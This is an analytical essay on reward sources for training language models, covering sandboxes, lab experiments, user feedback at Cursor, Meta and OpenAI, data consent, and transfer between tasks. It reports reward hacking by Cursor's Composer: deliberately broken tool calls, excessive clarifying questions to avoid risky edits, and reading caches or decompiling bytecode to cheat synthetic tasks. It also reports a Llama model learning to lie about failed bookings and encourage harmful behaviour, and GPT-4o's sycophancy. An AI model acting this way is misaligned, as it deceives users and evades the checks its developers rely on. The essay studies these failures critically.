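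The easiest option is to train on tasks that last minutes or hours. The model then learns nothing directly about what goes wrong in the third month of a project, so this works only if habits such as keeping notes and rechecking assumptions transfer to longer work.

### What researchers mean by "long-horizon"

Research papers usually call a task long-horizon because it has many steps, not because the result takes days to arrive. *Self-Credit* (2026) defines such a task as a series of turns with tools, followed by a final answer that earns 0 or 1. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* tested models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a mock online shop. It reports higher average success rates than the methods it was compared with. Both environments are simulated, so they can score an attempt without waiting for anything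 to happen outside the computer.

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses sparse and delayed feedback. The model attempts a task, receives feedback, writes a reflection on what happened and tries again. Training then reinforces successful second attempts and teaches the model to act that way on the first attempt. The largest gains the paper reports over other methods are 81 per cent in multi-step environments and 11 per cent on reasoning tasks with tools. The method only works if the task can be repeated.

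*KLong* (2026) trains on much longer tasks, where a full attempt can take more than 12 hours. According to the paper, that is too long for training on complete attempts. At that length, 100 successive updates would take at least 50 days. KLong therefore starts with a shorter time limit and raises it in stages, running several rollouts for each training sample. It cuts the attempts into overlapping pieces that fit into the model's context, and a judge model supplies the rewards.

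| Work | What makes the task long | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| *Self-Credit* | Many turns with tools | Final answer, scored 0 or 1 |
| *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* | Many commands in a simulation | Success at the end |
| *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* | Several steps with sparse feedback | Feedback from the environment |
| *KLong* | Up to 12 hours or more | Judge model |

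All four papers use long tasks in a sandbox, without waiting for a customer, a market or a physical process. Four papers are a small sample, but the training systems that *Depth Before Breadth* reviews also rely on dedicated environments for agents. Progress on long-horizon training is therefore good evidence that models can learn from longer chains of actions, but it does little to show that developers can train on real outcomes.

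### Physical experiments as rewards

A physical experiment is the clearest example of a real outcome, because whether a material superconducts at a given temperature does not depend on a grader's opinion. Laboratories also have an advantage over markets, because robots can test many recipes in parallel to produce the group of attempts that group-relative scoring needs. But each attempt is slow and expensive. Kourabi and Patel write that a single biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours, and that many take days.

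Periodic Labs, which Liam Fedus and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk founded in 2025, wants to build AI scientists that learn from its automated laboratory. Fedus has said that experiments become "our reward function for our agents", according to a company profile by Contrary Research. In the planned loop, a model reads the literature, runs simulations and chooses a material. Robots then mix and heat powders to make it, and the measured result is used to update the model.

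The training results the company has presented cover a narrower task. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Agarwal (2026) explained that Periodic started with identifying what a sample contains. The laboratory makes a material and measures how it scatters X-rays, which produces a pattern of peaks. The model searches databases of known crystal structures and predicts which ones are present. A physics program then checks how well those structures explain the measured pattern, and the reward is based on that fit.

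At the start of training, the best of several answers scored about 63 per cent. The average answer later reached that level, and the best answers improved too, so the model seems to have learned to solve problems it could not solve before. Agarwal said the improvement curves looked much like those for mathematics and code, even though the training used noisy data from real instruments.

This result is important for reinforcement learning in science, but its reward is close to a closed verifier. The measurement exists before the rollout begins, the model does nothing to the sample, and a program can grade any number of attempts at the same pattern. Agarwal called the task only "weakly" verifiable, and peaks from different structures can overlap. His slides listed physical laboratories as reward functions under "What's next?" and named tolerance of very stale data as a key requirement. Contrary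 Research wrote in June 2026 that Periodic's prospective valuation was based on early commercial traction rather than a demonstrated scientific breakthrough.

In other projects, a model uses experimental results without changing its weights. Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, studied an agent that searches for interventions that visibly alter cells. Across 800 replicated experiments, an agent that saw the results of earlier rounds made 53.4 per cent more discoveries than one that relied on what it already knew. In *LabEvolver* (2026), an agent pours liquids and adjusts acidity in a robotic laboratory, then stores lessons from that work and reuses them in later tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe a similar process in OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-5 revising a biology protocol, where the model proposed changes, received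 results and tried again. This approach doesn't need hundreds of weight updates, since even one result can inform the next decision, but the lessons help only while they remain in the model's context or its stored notes.

Lila Sciences claims more than Periodic has shown. Its *LILA's ADVANCED AI* advertises a network of laboratories "providing real-world training rewards", but gives no training method or results. The hosts of Latent Space's July 2026 podcast *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center* credit the company with over 10 trillion tokens of experimentally validated scientific reasoning. The token count is a poor measure of how many experiments Lila has run. At 10,000 tokens per piece of reasoning, there would be a billion pieces, and a laboratory that ran 1,000 experiments a day would need more than 2,700 years to give each its own experiment. Many pieces must therefore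 share a result, or be far longer than 10,000 tokens.

Lila Sciences acknowledges in a job notice that experiments take "days or weeks, not milliseconds". Better instruments can shorten some of that time. Latent Space reports that Lila rebuilt a test of how materials absorb gas so that it runs about 2,500 times faster. The same speedup would cut a 30-day measurement to about 17 minutes, and 100 successive updates that each wait for one such measurement from over eight years to about 29 hours. Biology offers less room for such gains because, as Lila's chief technology officer Andy Beam pointed out, nobody can speed up the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins.

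## Can the behaviour of users serve as the reward?

Users react to a model's work within seconds or hours, far sooner than most laboratory experiments produce a result. Cursor has trained two coding models on such reactions and reports modest improvements in both. Reactions are a less reliable reward in conversation, where people often approve of an answer because it is pleasant. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it flattered users, and the company thought that training on user ratings had probably contributed. Even Cursor uses rewards from users only to supplement training in simulated environments.

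### Four uses of deployment data

A company that trains on data from its product may be doing any of four things, only one of which uses a user's reaction directly as the reward.

A company may use its product as a source of tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, with a mix of tasks that matches the most common uses of the editor. Cursor's test set, CursorBench, comes from its own engineers' sessions. The median task has a 390-character description and needs changes to 181 lines of code. Public benchmarks have median descriptions of 1,185 to 3,055 characters, and two well-known ones need changes to 7 to 10 lines. Tasks taken from real work make a sandbox more realistic, but a program can still judge the results.

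A developer can also treat users' own work as examples to imitate. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a code-completion tool at Tencent Cloud. When the tool is about to suggest code, the software records the text on either side of the gap, waits until the programmer moves on, and treats whatever code then fills the gap as the right answer. A language model trims that code to the length of a single suggestion, and further checks remove unsuitable cases. After the model was trained on these examples, programmers accepted 35.7 per cent of its suggestions, up from 25.7 per cent. Dong and colleagues argue that a correction is more informative than a rating because it contains the answer the model should have given. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) also does without rewards. It extracts lessons from the text that a model encounters in use, such as error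 messages, and trains them into the model's weights.

A third option is to train a grader that predicts how users will react. Graders in 2022 worked the same way, but predicted the judgements of hired contractors. The grader can score any number of rollouts, so the rest of the training can take place in a sandbox. Meta has tested this approach by predicting whether users will react with a heart emoji.

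Finally, the developer can use each user reaction as the reward for the output that prompted it. This requires the developer to deploy every new version of the model in the live product to see how users respond. Cursor does this with both of its models.

### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor began with Tab, the model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the probability that the user accepts, then:

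expected reward = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 per cent chance averages -0.15. The model therefore maximises its average reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other parts of the code.

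This method doesn't need several attempts at the same task. It relies on the policy gradient theorem, a standard result that lets a developer use one action per situation to estimate how to change the model, provided there are enough situations to average over. A single reaction provides very little information, but Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

The theorem applies only if the actions come from the model that the developer is updating. After an update, the reactions already collected are to an older model's suggestions, so the developer must release the new version to collect more. In September 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. Jain called this unusual, since most developers trained on fixed datasets or used paid labellers, and released new models every few months.

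The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Programmers therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If they had previously accepted 30 of every 100, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. The gain seems to have come mainly from withholding bad suggestions. Programmers benefit from fewer interruptions, but this is a much smaller achievement than learning to write better code.

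Acceptance is also an imperfect sign of value. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that a heavy focus on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company therefore began to optimise its Copilot assistant for the number of characters that users accept and keep, among other measures. Rejections can be ambiguous too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's loop in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who stops to read the suggestion carefully can therefore give it a negative reward.

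### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer takes on whole tasks, so its users have more to react to. Jackson and colleagues described its training cycle in March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from customers' sessions, uses the customers' reactions to update Composer's weights, and checks the new version for regressions on CursorBench and other tests before releasing it. Each cycle takes about five hours.

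That speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues write that the reward is noisy even with fresh data and that training needs large batches to make progress. Older data would make training harder and could push a behaviour past the point where it helps. For example, users might complain that Composer explains too little, and an update might make its explanations longer. If training kept using complaints about the old version, the explanations would keep getting longer after users were satisfied.

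Although five hours is fast for a product release, it allows only four or five cycles a day, which is slow for reinforcement learning. A loop like this is better suited to refining a competent model than to developing most of its capabilities.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which compare versions by showing them to different users. The share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3 per cent. If these are relative changes, a starting share of 80 edits in every 100 would have risen to about 82.

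A test of this kind can be good evidence that customers reacted differently to the new version, because each customer gets a version at random. It is weaker evidence that the code improved, since a programmer may keep an edit for months before noticing a security flaw in it. The measures probably also resemble the rewards Composer was trained on, and a model can improve on such measures without improving in other ways. Cursor chose which results to publish, and gave no starting rates, numbers of users or margins of error.

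### How Composer exploited its reward

Composer found at least two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. One was to write invalid requests to tools, such as one that reads a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an incorrectly formatted request, so those examples never received a negative reward. Composer learned to write broken requests on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Training made its other responses to hard tasks less likely, so broken requests became more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting them as failures.

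The second hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward always favoured asking another question. The rate of editing would have collapsed if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

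Tab also receives no reward when it makes no suggestion, and there the effect is desirable because the programmer can keep typing. But a customer who gives Composer a job wants it done. Excessive caution could even improve one of the measures Cursor published. Imagine that Composer makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 72, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 8. Users keep 80 per cent overall. If Composer stops attempting the risky edits, that share rises to 90 per cent, but users get eight fewer edits that they would have kept. Nothing in Cursor's account suggests that the reported gain arose this way, but a developer still needs to track how much work the model attempts as well as how much of it users keep.

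Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in a live product, where any stage from data collection to the reward formula may contain a flaw. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a sandbox gets a higher score, whereas real users want the work finished and will object if it isn't, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

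This argument holds only if users can tell that something is wrong and the reward reflects their displeasure. Programmers are in a good position to tell, because they can run the code. But Cursor's second example gives the argument little support, because the reward had been encouraging the excessive questions, and Cursor's engineers discovered them by monitoring the rate of edits.

### More synthetic tasks at the same company

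Cursor still trains its models in the sandbox. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor trained that model on 25 times more synthetic tasks than Composer 2. In some of these tasks, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase and the model has to rebuild it. The codebase's tests supply the reward, so they are a closed verifier. Cursor needed harder tasks because the model had begun to solve most of the existing ones during training.

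Composer also hacked the reward on the synthetic tasks. In one case it used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both hacks with automated monitoring tools, so at least some cheating in a sandbox can be detected.

In the announcement, Cursor attributes the improvement to larger-scale training, more complex RL environments and new learning methods, and doesn't mention rewards from users. It may well still use them to refine models after release. Few companies have such easy access to users' reactions, yet Cursor greatly expanded its use of closed verifiers within months of describing its live training. This is evidence against the idea that user behaviour is replacing checkable tasks, at least in coding.

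Longer tasks may make user feedback rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging a complete result. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours at a time, and are adapting the loop to this.

### When approval rewards manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model can earn approval by doing harm. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model had already been through safety training and rarely behaved badly at the start.

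In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users told an AI therapist about a harmful desire, such as using drugs again, and rewarded it for encouraging them, which it learned to do within a few rounds of training.

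This can happen even when few users are susceptible. When only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. An average over all users would barely change as a result. Widely used tests for flattery and toxic language also often showed no change in the trained models.

Two safeguards also performed poorly. Adding safety examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the trained model from lying, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking at all, which was harder to detect.

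These experiments involved no real people, and Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic. But they cite another 2024 study, by Wen and colleagues, that did involve real people. It found that training on human approval could teach models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. The problem can therefore arise even in coding, when the rater can't check the work properly.

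### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Five months later, OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

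OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller explanation. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing rewards, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial in isolation. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It thought users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Since the update combined several changes, the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings, and OpenAI did not disclose how much weight the new reward had.

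*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the first statement, in which OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A person may enjoy praise and later regret the decision it encouraged, but the rating records only the first reaction.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and had no specific test for flattery. If the same preference shapes both the training reward and the A/B test, the test can't reveal that the preference is the problem. Cursor's A/B results are open to a similar objection, although users are less likely to approve of a program that fails to run than of excessive flattery.

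OpenAI monitored early use, including feedback from users, and within two days of completing the release it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. This partly supports the claim that real users catch problems that a developer's own tests miss, although they caught this one only after OpenAI had released the model to everyone.

OpenAI did not give up on users' ratings, which it said were often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It promised to test for flattery before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results were good. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes a more sceptical view from Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the 2022 paper on human feedback. He wrote that "including thumbs up data at all is risky", because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

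### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta varied the weight of the user-based reward and kept the other weights fixed, which allows a closer look at the trade-off. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Users do this for only about 0.1 per cent of messages, so the researchers raised the share with hearts to 10 per cent in the million examples they used to train a grader to predict hearts. They then trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts.

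| Weight of predicted hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The weights for helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 throughout, and each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. At a starting rate of 0.1 per cent, a 28 per cent increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. But the score from Meta's helpfulness grader fell by 16 per cent.

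People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the model learned to say goodbye. When hearts had the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both versions of Meta's model trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which was too few. This was an unintended effect of how the reward worked, as was Composer's habit of asking too many.

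Before this training, the grader's average scores for ten earlier models had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts from real users, where 1 would be a perfect match. But none of those models had been trained to raise the grader's scores, so its accuracy on them was a poor guide to how well it would work as a reward.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with continued use. New users whose share of messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. That is a very large difference, since hearts appear on only about one message in a thousand, and the comparison doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay. Even if it did, companies want continued use, but it may not be good for users. The grader also penalised some appropriate refusals, because people seldom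 reward refusals, and Meta relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

The hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where the model's tone matters a lot and nobody can test whether its advice was sound. Cursor's rewards are probably more reliable, mainly because code has to work. Training on user behaviour could make a model useful in one product and ingratiating in another.

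### Consent and contracts

Training on behaviour requires permission to record it, and the customers with the most valuable work are often the least willing to give permission. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on data from users who have Privacy Mode on, and its agreements generally prevent the companies that supply its other models from storing or training on that data. If Privacy Mode is off, Cursor may store users' code, prompts and editing actions and train its models on them. It may also pass prompts and some usage data to an outside developer when a user selects that developer's model, except for accounts created before 15 October 2025.

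Equal Experts' guide *Cursor*, citing a privacy policy from November 2024, reports that Privacy Mode was turned on automatically for business and enterprise accounts, while people on free and individual paid plans had to turn it on themselves. Under that policy, Cursor's rewards would come mainly from individuals and small teams, and little would come from large companies' private codebases, with their long projects and unusual conventions. Jackson and colleagues hope to tailor Composer to particular organisations, whose coding habits differ from the average, but each organisation would presumably have to agree to share its data.

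Agreement also means less when it is the default setting, because many people never look at such settings. The code on a programmer's screen may belong to an employer or a client who was never asked. With chatbots, the problem is more personal. Each example Meta used to train its grader could include up to ten turns of conversation, and hearts were especially common in conversations about emotional bonds with the AI.

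Users' permission can also remain in force after the company that obtained it is sold. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. In its Composer 2.5 announcement, Cursor had said it was training a much larger model with SpaceX's AI unit and expected a major leap in capability, partly because of the two companies' "combined data". The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX introduced an AI agent that August, though an investigation does not establish that any data reached SpaceX. Four days after the purchase, Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that Cursor had turned on a new code-hosting service by default for paying customers without publishing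 terms for the data it would hold.

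## Does training on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that cannot be checked?

If training on checkable tasks also improved a model's other work, developers could stay with closed verifiers and still get better models for law, medicine and research. It would then matter less that users reward flattery, that some results take months and that models can fool graders. If this transfer is weak, developers have to find other rewards for such work, even if those rewards are flawed.

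Results from published experiments are mixed. Training on mathematics often improves a model at coding and science questions, but it can also make the model worse at following instructions, and the effect depends on the starting model. In the experiment closest to a direct test, training with a closed verifier made a small model much better at open-ended conversation, but training with a reward model improved it more.

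### From mathematics to other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems. One version was trained by RL, with a reward for correct final answers, and the other by supervised fine-tuning to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. Both became much better at mathematics. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, the RL version rose from 29.7 to 40.6 per cent, while the fine-tuned version fell to 21.9. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the RL version stayed at about 70 per cent and the fine-tuned version dropped to 42.3. RL also changed the model's output probabilities much less than fine-tuning did, which may be why it did less damage to other abilities.

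The researchers summarise transfer in one number:

transferability index = 100 × average relative gain on other tests ÷ average relative gain in mathematics

The RL version scored +79.6 on other reasoning tests and +29.3 on tests that need little reasoning. Most of the first figure comes from ACPBench, a planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511 per cent. Most of the second comes from CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, or 182 per cent. The other three tests in CoQA's group gained between 1 and 14 per cent.

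In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later used the same mathematics data to train the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, as well as Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table gives scores in per cent before and after RL on mathematics alone.

| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
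| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

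The untrained Qwen model scored 10.7 on ACPBench in Huan and colleagues' study and 54.3 in Cheng and colleagues', so much of the gain that Huan and colleagues report may come from how they tested the original model. The two studies' Qwen results agree on coding, science and planning but disagree on following instructions and spotting false statements. The runs were not identical, since Huan and colleagues' model reached 55.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME and Cheng and colleagues' reached 33.1. Gemma, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained little in mathematics and scored lower in science and planning. Mathematics training also lowered Qwen's score on a test of when to refuse harmful requests, from 74.0 to 66.3.

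To explain such mixed results, Cheng and colleagues looked at how Qwen solved problems. They sampled 16 answers per question before and after training, and had a language model sort them by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding problem, half of the answers used binary search before training, and all of them did afterwards. About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a method missing from the original 16, although the original model might have found it with more attempts. In their account, RL mainly changes which methods a model tends to use, so performance on a new task improves if the task needs a method that worked on the training problems, and declines if it needs one that training has made rare.

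### Law, finance and medicine

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most discouraging results. It compares 18 openly available models with their versions from before RL. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points on tests from the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points on other tests. Results varied widely between models. Outside its training field, one model lost 27.9 points and another gained 24.3.

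Because those models differed in many ways, the researchers also trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, each on 40,000 problems from a different field. The copy trained on mathematics improved at mathematics and coding but got worse at a group of tests that included law, finance and medicine. The copy trained on questions from such knowledge-heavy subjects also got worse at those tests, though it improved at mathematics. The first copy's decline may therefore reflect how little law or medicine so small a model knows, rather than a failure of transfer. A reward for correct answers does little to teach that knowledge. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, its scores outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points.

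Even transfer between mathematics and code is unreliable. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on mathematics made a model 13.35 per cent better at logic puzzles but 3.23 per cent worse at coding. Training on mathematics and puzzles together cut the coding score by 22.56 per cent, and adding code to the mix prevented this drop. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compares how training on different subjects changes a model's weights, and reports that the changes from mathematics and code often point away from the rest. It suggests that models such as Qwen3 learn these two fields so well in pretraining that RL only refines skills they already have.

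The founder of a company that builds RL environments expressed a similar view to Barber and Denain, saying that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other capabilities. No published measurement supports this opinion, and the founder may earn more by selling other kinds of task.

### From short coding tasks to long ones

Transfer looks stronger within coding. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the model's work passed, but it fell to zero if the work broke existing features. Scores rose by 4.7 to 20.0 points on all six outside coding benchmarks they tried. On SWE-Marathon, which gives agents up to ten hours to build a complete system, the model finished 5 of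 20 tasks, up from 1, although it had never trained on anything that long. The SWE-Marathon result comes from a single run on 20 tasks, and the researchers' employer, Surge AI, sells training tasks of this kind.

After reading pairs of attempts, Mehta and colleagues concluded that the model had learned better working habits but few new facts. The model implemented the whole specification, based its tests on the requirements instead of on its own code, and kept track of what had to keep working. Toner names other general habits that models seem to have picked up from mathematics and code, such as going back after a mistake and splitting a problem into parts. Lawyers and doctors need the same habits. Mehta and colleagues also cite their group's earlier work, in which training on office tasks that involved no programming raised a model's score on a coding benchmark from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent.

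### From checked answers to open-ended ones

A program can score all the tests so far, just as it can score the training tasks. Even the law and medicine tests had reference answers. These results measure transfer to new subjects and longer tasks, but not to work that has no correct answer.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this kind of transfer more directly. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm, each on 5,000 prompts of competition mathematics, questions from many subjects, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from checking the final answer or from a reward model that was trained on human preferences and was never given a correct answer. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge, here a larger Qwen model, prefers the trained model's reply to another model's.

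| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many subjects, answer check | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training only on mathematics with checked answers raised the Arena-Hard score by 37.7 points, which was 71 per cent of the gain from training on chat prompts with a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, the corresponding figure was 45 per cent. Transfer was therefore large but incomplete. More checked data did not seem to help, since another model, General-Reasoner-4B, trained on 46 times as many checked questions and scored about the same as the model trained on mathematics.

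The two mathematics runs used the same problems in the same order, so only the reward differed. Replacing the answer check with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.6 on Arena-Hard. With questions from many subjects, the same change added 12.7 and 7.8 points. In competition mathematics, there is little to judge beyond whether the answer is right, so the choice of reward matters more when a prompt allows many good replies.

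Training on chat requests also improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. This may be because the reward model gives higher scores to sound reasoning. But the base model may already have had much of this ability, as the experiments with random and intrinsic rewards suggested for other Qwen models. If so, part of the improvement in conversation may also come from ability the model already had rather than from skill carried over from mathematics.

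Yin and colleagues used models, not people, to judge the replies. When they switched the judge to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the lead of chat training over training on checked mathematics shrank from 15.2 to 7.7 points on Arena-Hard. They tested only single replies from small models, not long tasks. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) reports a similar shortfall, with an average score on open-ended tasks of 22.6 after training on mathematics alone and 30.7 after training on a mixture.

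Yin and colleagues trained a copy of the model first on mathematics with checked answers, then on chat scored by the reward model. It reached 83.2 per cent on MATH-500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard. Both scores were higher than with either kind of training alone, but this copy also received twice as much training.

### Results on professional work

The strongest models offer only indirect evidence, because their developers do not publish comparisons like these. One can still compare the models' results on checkable tests with their results on work that people judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The Remote Labor Index, by contrast, consists of 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts them at over 6,000 hours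 of professional work, or about 25 hours each. Human evaluators decide whether an agent's result is at least as good as a paid professional's.

When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent managed this on 2.5 per cent of projects. Scale AI, which helped create the index and also sells training environments, used that figure in a conference talk, *New Frontier of AI*, to argue that progress is fast where correctness is easy to check and slow elsewhere. By July 2026 the best score had risen to 16.1 per cent, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes that score to Anthropic's Fable 5 and gives 8.3 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

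The gap between 98 per cent in mathematics and 16 per cent on freelance projects is weak evidence that transfer has failed, because models do far better on GDPval, another benchmark of professional work that people judge. GDPval's tasks come from 44 occupations, and in updated results the best model matched or beat industry experts in roughly 74 per cent of comparisons. A program can't settle quality on either benchmark, so something else must explain most of the difference between 16 and 74 per cent. The length of the freelance projects and their video, audio and 3D files are likely reasons. In its own talk, Scale AI attributed 70 to 80 per cent of agents' failures on a test with images to visual perception, and a model that misreads an image such as a floor plan will fail whichever reward it trained on.

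Rising scores are just as hard to interpret. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the newer models on the Remote Labor Index also had better supporting software. Between models, a developer may also change the pretraining data, buy more examples from experts and add model graders, which can improve open-ended work directly. Toner describes this problem with OpenAI's Deep Research. Its skill could have transferred from mathematics and code, or OpenAI could have found a way to grade web research automatically at scale. For the same reason, outsiders cannot confirm Amodei's claim that he already sees substantial transfer.

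Both benchmarks also leave out much of what makes professional work hard to check. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A real client may not know what they want until they see a draft.

### A comparison that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would train several copies of one strong base model, varying only the source of the reward. The prompts, algorithm and total computing power, including the grader's, would stay the same. One copy would learn from a closed verifier and another from a model grader. A third, trained on random rewards, would show how much improvement almost any training would bring out.

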